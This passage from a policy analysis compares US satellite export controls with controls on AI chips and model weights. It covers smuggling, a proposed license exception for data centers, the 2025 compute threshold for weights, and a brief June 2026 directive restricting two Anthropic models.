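Satellites fit that argument well, because the 1999 law did not bind European sellers. By the same test, the restrictions on chip-making machines are easier to defend than the Diffusion Rule was, because the main suppliers joined in. The rule's caps angered countries whose cooperation Washington needed.

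### Why chips are harder to control

The number of individual chips BIS approved for China in six months is more than 130 times the number of satellite shipments American companies made to all destinations in the first two and a half years after the transfer. A small leak also matters more with chips than with minor satellite parts such as brackets. If exporters sent 500,000 H200s abroad and 1 percent were diverted, the recipient would have 5,000 chips with a combined TPP of 79 million, more than six times the amount that now requires a license for remote use.

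Chips are easier to smuggle than satellites. Anyone with a telescope and the right software can follow a satellite in orbit, and its owner cannot hide for long which country controls it. A chip can pass through several warehouses and end up in an unmarked building. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is so wide that officials cannot tell whether smuggling is minor or comparable to the licensed trade.

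**Remote use.** A foreign customer can also buy images from a satellite it does not own, but the satellite's operator decides where it points and can withhold an image. By contrast, a data center operator usually does not look at what its customers compute, and many customers would leave if it did.

A fixed performance limit covers more ordinary products as chips improve. Nvidia's leading chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000 in 2020 and 36,000 in 2024. The TPP limit of 4,800 started just below the best chip on the market but soon covered consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the company made a slower version for China. The old munitions-list limits for radiation-hardened circuits had the same problem in 2014, when ordinary products were about to meet them. Satellite telescopes improve more slowly, and the 2017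 aperture limit is still usable, though dated.

BIS could set the limit as a share of the best chip on sale, so that it rose automatically. At 20 percent, the limit would be 7,200 if the best chip had a TPP of 36,000. But the performance at which a chip becomes dangerous may not rise at the same rate. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a chip that was harmless when the best models needed ten times as much computing power may not stay harmless. A fixed limit with a mandatory yearly review would be less convenient for exporters, but it would make officials consider what the chip can now do.

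### An STA-style exception for chips

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore with no Chinese owners wants to buy 500 servers, each with eight H200s. The 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 63 million. The seller has needed a license for such a sale since November 19, although an American company could receive the same servers in Singapore without one. An exception modeled on STA would let the seller ship the servers without applying for a license.

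STA's eligibility list, signed statement and shipment report would carry over. They would not be enough, because they govern where an item goes, and a chip can do harm without moving. A workable version would need at least these conditions:

1. The buyer discloses its owners, and neither it nor any parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau.
2. The buyer has operated a data center for some years and has previously received chips under an ordinary license without problems.
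3. The buyer and its affiliates stay under a yearly cap, which here might be 80 million TPP, or about 5,000 H200s.
4. The seller reports every chip's serial number, and the buyer confirms each month that the chip is still installed at the stated address.
5. The buyer identifies the companies behind its large accounts and keeps its combined rentals to companies from D:5 countries and Macau below 12 million TPP.
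6. American officials may inspect the site, and the buyer loses the exception if it cannot account for its chips or its customers.

The fifth condition is the most likely to matter in daily business. If the Singapore company rents 600 H200s to a Chinese game developer, it has used 9.5 million of its 12 million TPP limit. A request for 300 more from a second Chinese customer would bring the total to 14.2 million, and the company would have to refuse or apply for a license. But it could only count this request toward the limit if it knew that the second customer, which might itself be registered in Singapore, had a Chinese parent.

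Random inspections would work well for satellite parts, but they are less effective for AI chips, which disappear a whole server at a time. Suppose the buyer has resold five of its 500 servers, or 1 percent. An inspector who checks 38 servers at random, containing about 300 chips, has a one-in-three chance of discovering that any are missing. To have a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to check 225 servers. An automated monthly count of every serial number, backed by a few visits to test whether the count has been falsified, would cost less and reveal more missing chips.

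The second condition excludes new companies, which is unfair to honest ones, but the threat of losing the exception deters only buyers that expect to need more chips. A company set up for a single resale would sign any statement. Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. A company like that could have qualified for an exception that required only a Singapore address and a signature. A first purchase under an ordinary license would give officials a chance to examine the buyer before trusting its word.

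## Using the satellite design for model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a computer file. Without them, the model's program produces meaningless output. The United States has tried twice to put export controls on advanced models. The first was a rule on weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced, and the second was a letter to one company that stayed in force for 18 days.

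### The control BIS wrote in January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule that also capped chip exports, created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered unpublished weights if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps, to train the model. Its notes explain how to count them. For a simple network:

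operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns, and D is the amount of training data. For language models, data is counted in tokens, or fragments of words. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

BIS chose that level because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS expected the next generation of models to make weapons development and cyberattacks considerably easier.

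Operations used in later fine-tuning also counted toward the threshold. A company could have avoided the threshold by training a small model on a large model's output and reporting only the small model's operations. To limit this, BIS required developers to count the operations used to generate the data if more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data from another model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, developers had to count the operations used to train it too. A direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

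An exporter would have needed a license to export to any country unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 close allies and met security conditions. The table shows the treatment of a closed model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | No license if the facility meets the security conditions |
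| Sends them to an American company's data center in Poland | No license if the facility meets the security conditions |
| Sends them to a Polish company in Poland | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Sends them to a Chinese company | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Lets a Polish company use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights | Outside the EAR |

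Poland would have had an allowance for chips but none for model weights. BIS reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of all of the model's capabilities. It also ruled out the use of License Exception STA for weights, though that exception is available for satellite exports to close allies.

The security conditions required the recipient to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet its staff and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the recipient had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed channel. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, so the stricter requirement would apply to interfaces that allowed about 127 kilobytes per second or more.

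These conditions applied only to exported weights, so they did not protect a copy that a developer kept in Virginia. They were due to take effect in January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that by then BIS had told its officials not to enforce any of the rule. As a result, there are no license records to show how the control would have worked.

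### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law-firm analysis, explains that the company now needed a license to give any foreign person access to the models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

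According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The lawyer Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later he lifted it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

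The original letter treated a user in London like one in Beijing, much as the 1999 law had treated a satellite for a British customer like one to be launched in China. Commerce added an exemption for trusted recipients only after the models had become unavailable.

The letter's legal basis was also disputed. One of its two grounds was a power to control emerging technologies, and the other concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the second ground an unprecedented basis for a worldwide requirement. The letter departed from BIS's earlier advice that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

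### US law and bills in December 2026

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights, because the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The replacement rule restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent, which limits what they can train, but it does not require a license to transfer finished weights. Commerce could send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but that letter would face the same legal objections.

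The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June, would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That would encourage companies to publish weights, which is nearly the opposite of requiring a license to export them.

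A new licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Training compute as a threshold

A 0.50 m telescope aperture will limit image detail in 2040 just as it did in 2017. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has no such fixed relation to what the model can do.

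BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research showing that more compute goes with better results for a given model design. But better designs can reach the same performance with less compute. If improved methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in January 2027. A developer could then match the original model with about a ninth of the compute that brought it under control.

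Compute is also a poor indicator of what a model is for. BIS warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help someone make a weapon, and such a specialized model might need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can measure a satellite's mirror but cannot determine training compute from the weights alone. The file reveals the number of parameters but not how much data the developer used, so BIS would have had to rely on the developer's records.

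Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they know in advance whether a control based on compute will apply. Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly, but they come later and can miss abilities that the testers don't know how to bring out.

BIS partly corrected for progress by letting the threshold rise, a mechanism the satellite limits lack. The entry did not cover a closed model if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not be controlled.

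However, the adjustment worked in only one direction. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that better training methods should not reduce the number. As training became more efficient, increasingly capable models would therefore have fallen outside the control.

### Copies and inspections

Under STA, the buyer signs a statement, and officials can later check that the item is where it should be. This works poorly for a file of model weights. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive and take less than half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A buyer who makes an illegal copy still has the original, so an inspector who finds it in place learns nothing about other copies.

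Access logs could help, but a dishonest buyer may control them. The developer might recognize its model if someone sold access to it publicly, but probably not if an intelligence agency ran it on its own computers.

Thieves who take 1 percent of a shipment of chips also get only 1 percent of the computing power, while thieves who take one copy of a model get the whole model. Suppose each site holding the weights has an independent 2 percent chance of theft each year. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10 percent. With 20 sites, it is about 33 percent, even though every site is as secure as before. This supports limiting the number of copies abroad, which was never necessary under the satellite rules.

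### Published weights and remote use

The EAR do not cover published information, so a developer that could not get a license to send its weights to Poland could have released them to the whole world, including China. Under 4E091, anyone could also modify a published model and export the result without a license unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the model's training operations, whichever was higher. The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, and BIS would have had to resolve this discrepancy before enforcing the limit.

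Publication has a very different role in the exception for university research satellites. Readers of a published satellite design still have to build the satellite, but anyone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run the model.

The exclusion has at least one exception. Since 2020, BIS has kept control of files that are ready for making gun parts on a 3D printer, even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would have to survive the constitutional questions that Vagle raises, and it could stop only a first release, because a license requirement can't retrieve files that are already on computers around the world.

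BIS also had policy reasons for not controlling open weights. It judged that their benefits outweighed the risks "for now", because small companies and independent researchers could build on the models and test them for dangers. It knew of no open model above the threshold at the time.

BIS deliberately left remote use unrestricted so that foreign customers could benefit from advanced models while the developers kept the weights. A developer that runs the model itself can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards. But the warning that led to the June 2026 directive was about people who could get around the safeguards without having the weights. If they can do so reliably, keeping the weights at home provides much less protection.

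### The lead over open models

A control on closed weights can deny a capability only while no open model has it. Suppose the best open model is Chinese and about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that rate, a foreign company that applied for a closed model's weights on the day the model was released would wait through about two-thirds of that lead. If open models kept up the same pace, a refusal would keep that level of general ability from the company for only about another month.

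The lead could be longer in a dangerous ability, such as hacking, than in general performance. Software companies could use that time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. Developers also have unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

Supporters of tiered control can therefore argue that even a short delay is useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted advanced weights to spread in stages so that officials could learn the risks of each generation before it spread further. Supporters can also argue that few legitimate customers would have been harmed, because most developers were not sharing their best weights anyway and foreign customers could still use the models remotely.

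The opposing argument is that customers who are refused go elsewhere. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written in early 2025, warned that exempting open weights gave countries in the middle tier a reason to build on open models. China, the most prolific contributor to those models, could then lead a rival system. The argument resembles the complaint that the ITAR had led European satellite makers to avoid American parts.

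China became the most prolific contributor while the United States enforced no control on weights, so such a control cannot have caused China's rise. But if the best Chinese open model is only three months behind, the warning is more serious than when CSIS wrote. A Polish bank that wants a model on its own computers could download the Chinese one and give up little. In early 2025, BIS could still count on closed American models being clearly ahead.

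The June directive also weakened the argument that remote use is an adequate substitute. Foreign companies that depended on Fable lost it overnight because of a dispute that did not involve them. A company that holds its own copy of the weights does not face that risk. There are no published figures on how many companies switched to open models afterward.

Khawam takes a position between the two, arguing that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right points. Those points must come before publication, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published. Chips are an obvious one, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

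### What could carry over

Four parts of the satellite system could still be useful for closed weights if the government treats them as ways to delay the spread of a capability.

**Security plans before transfer.** Some satellite license applications must include a technology plan that the Defense Department has approved. Under 4E091, an exporter using the exception had to make sure that the foreign facility met the conditions, but no official had to approve the facility first. Advance approval makes more sense for weights than for satellite parts, because a later inspection cannot undo a theft. The same standards should apply to copies in the United States, but that would require authority beyond export law.

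**Standing permission for vetted recipients.** STA relies mainly on the recipient's country. For weights, the security of the data center matters more, and a careless company in Germany may be a greater risk than a careful one in Poland. BIS could approve individual sites, limit their number and let developers send new versions of a model to those sites without a new application. The trusted partner arrangement of June 2026 was a hurried version of this. A list drawn up in advance, with published criteria, might have let Commerce restrict the models without causing Anthropic to shut them down worldwide.

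The two-year review cycle that the White House ordered for space export controls would be too slow for model weights, because open models could pass a threshold several times in that period. An expiry date would work better than a promise to review, because delay by officials would end the control instead of prolonging it. For example, a threshold could lapse after six months unless BIS renewed it with evidence that no open model had caught up.

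**Separate treatment of know-how.** ECCN 9E515 covers the knowledge needed to build satellites separately from the satellites themselves, but 4E091 covered only model weights. BIS assumed that rivals who obtained the other elements of a model could not do much without the weights or enough chips to train their own model. Yet it acknowledged that unpublished methods let developers of closed models get more from the same compute. A stolen model falls behind within months, while a rival with enough chips can keep using a better training method on every new model it builds. BIS made the same point about satellites in 2014, when it refused to control only the hardware.

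A control on know-how would be difficult to apply inside AI companies, because telling a foreign colleague about a method can count as an export. The June directive at first covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem for weights by exempting regular employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 allies. A control on training methods would need a similar exemption, and it would also have to leave out published research, which the EAR do not cover.
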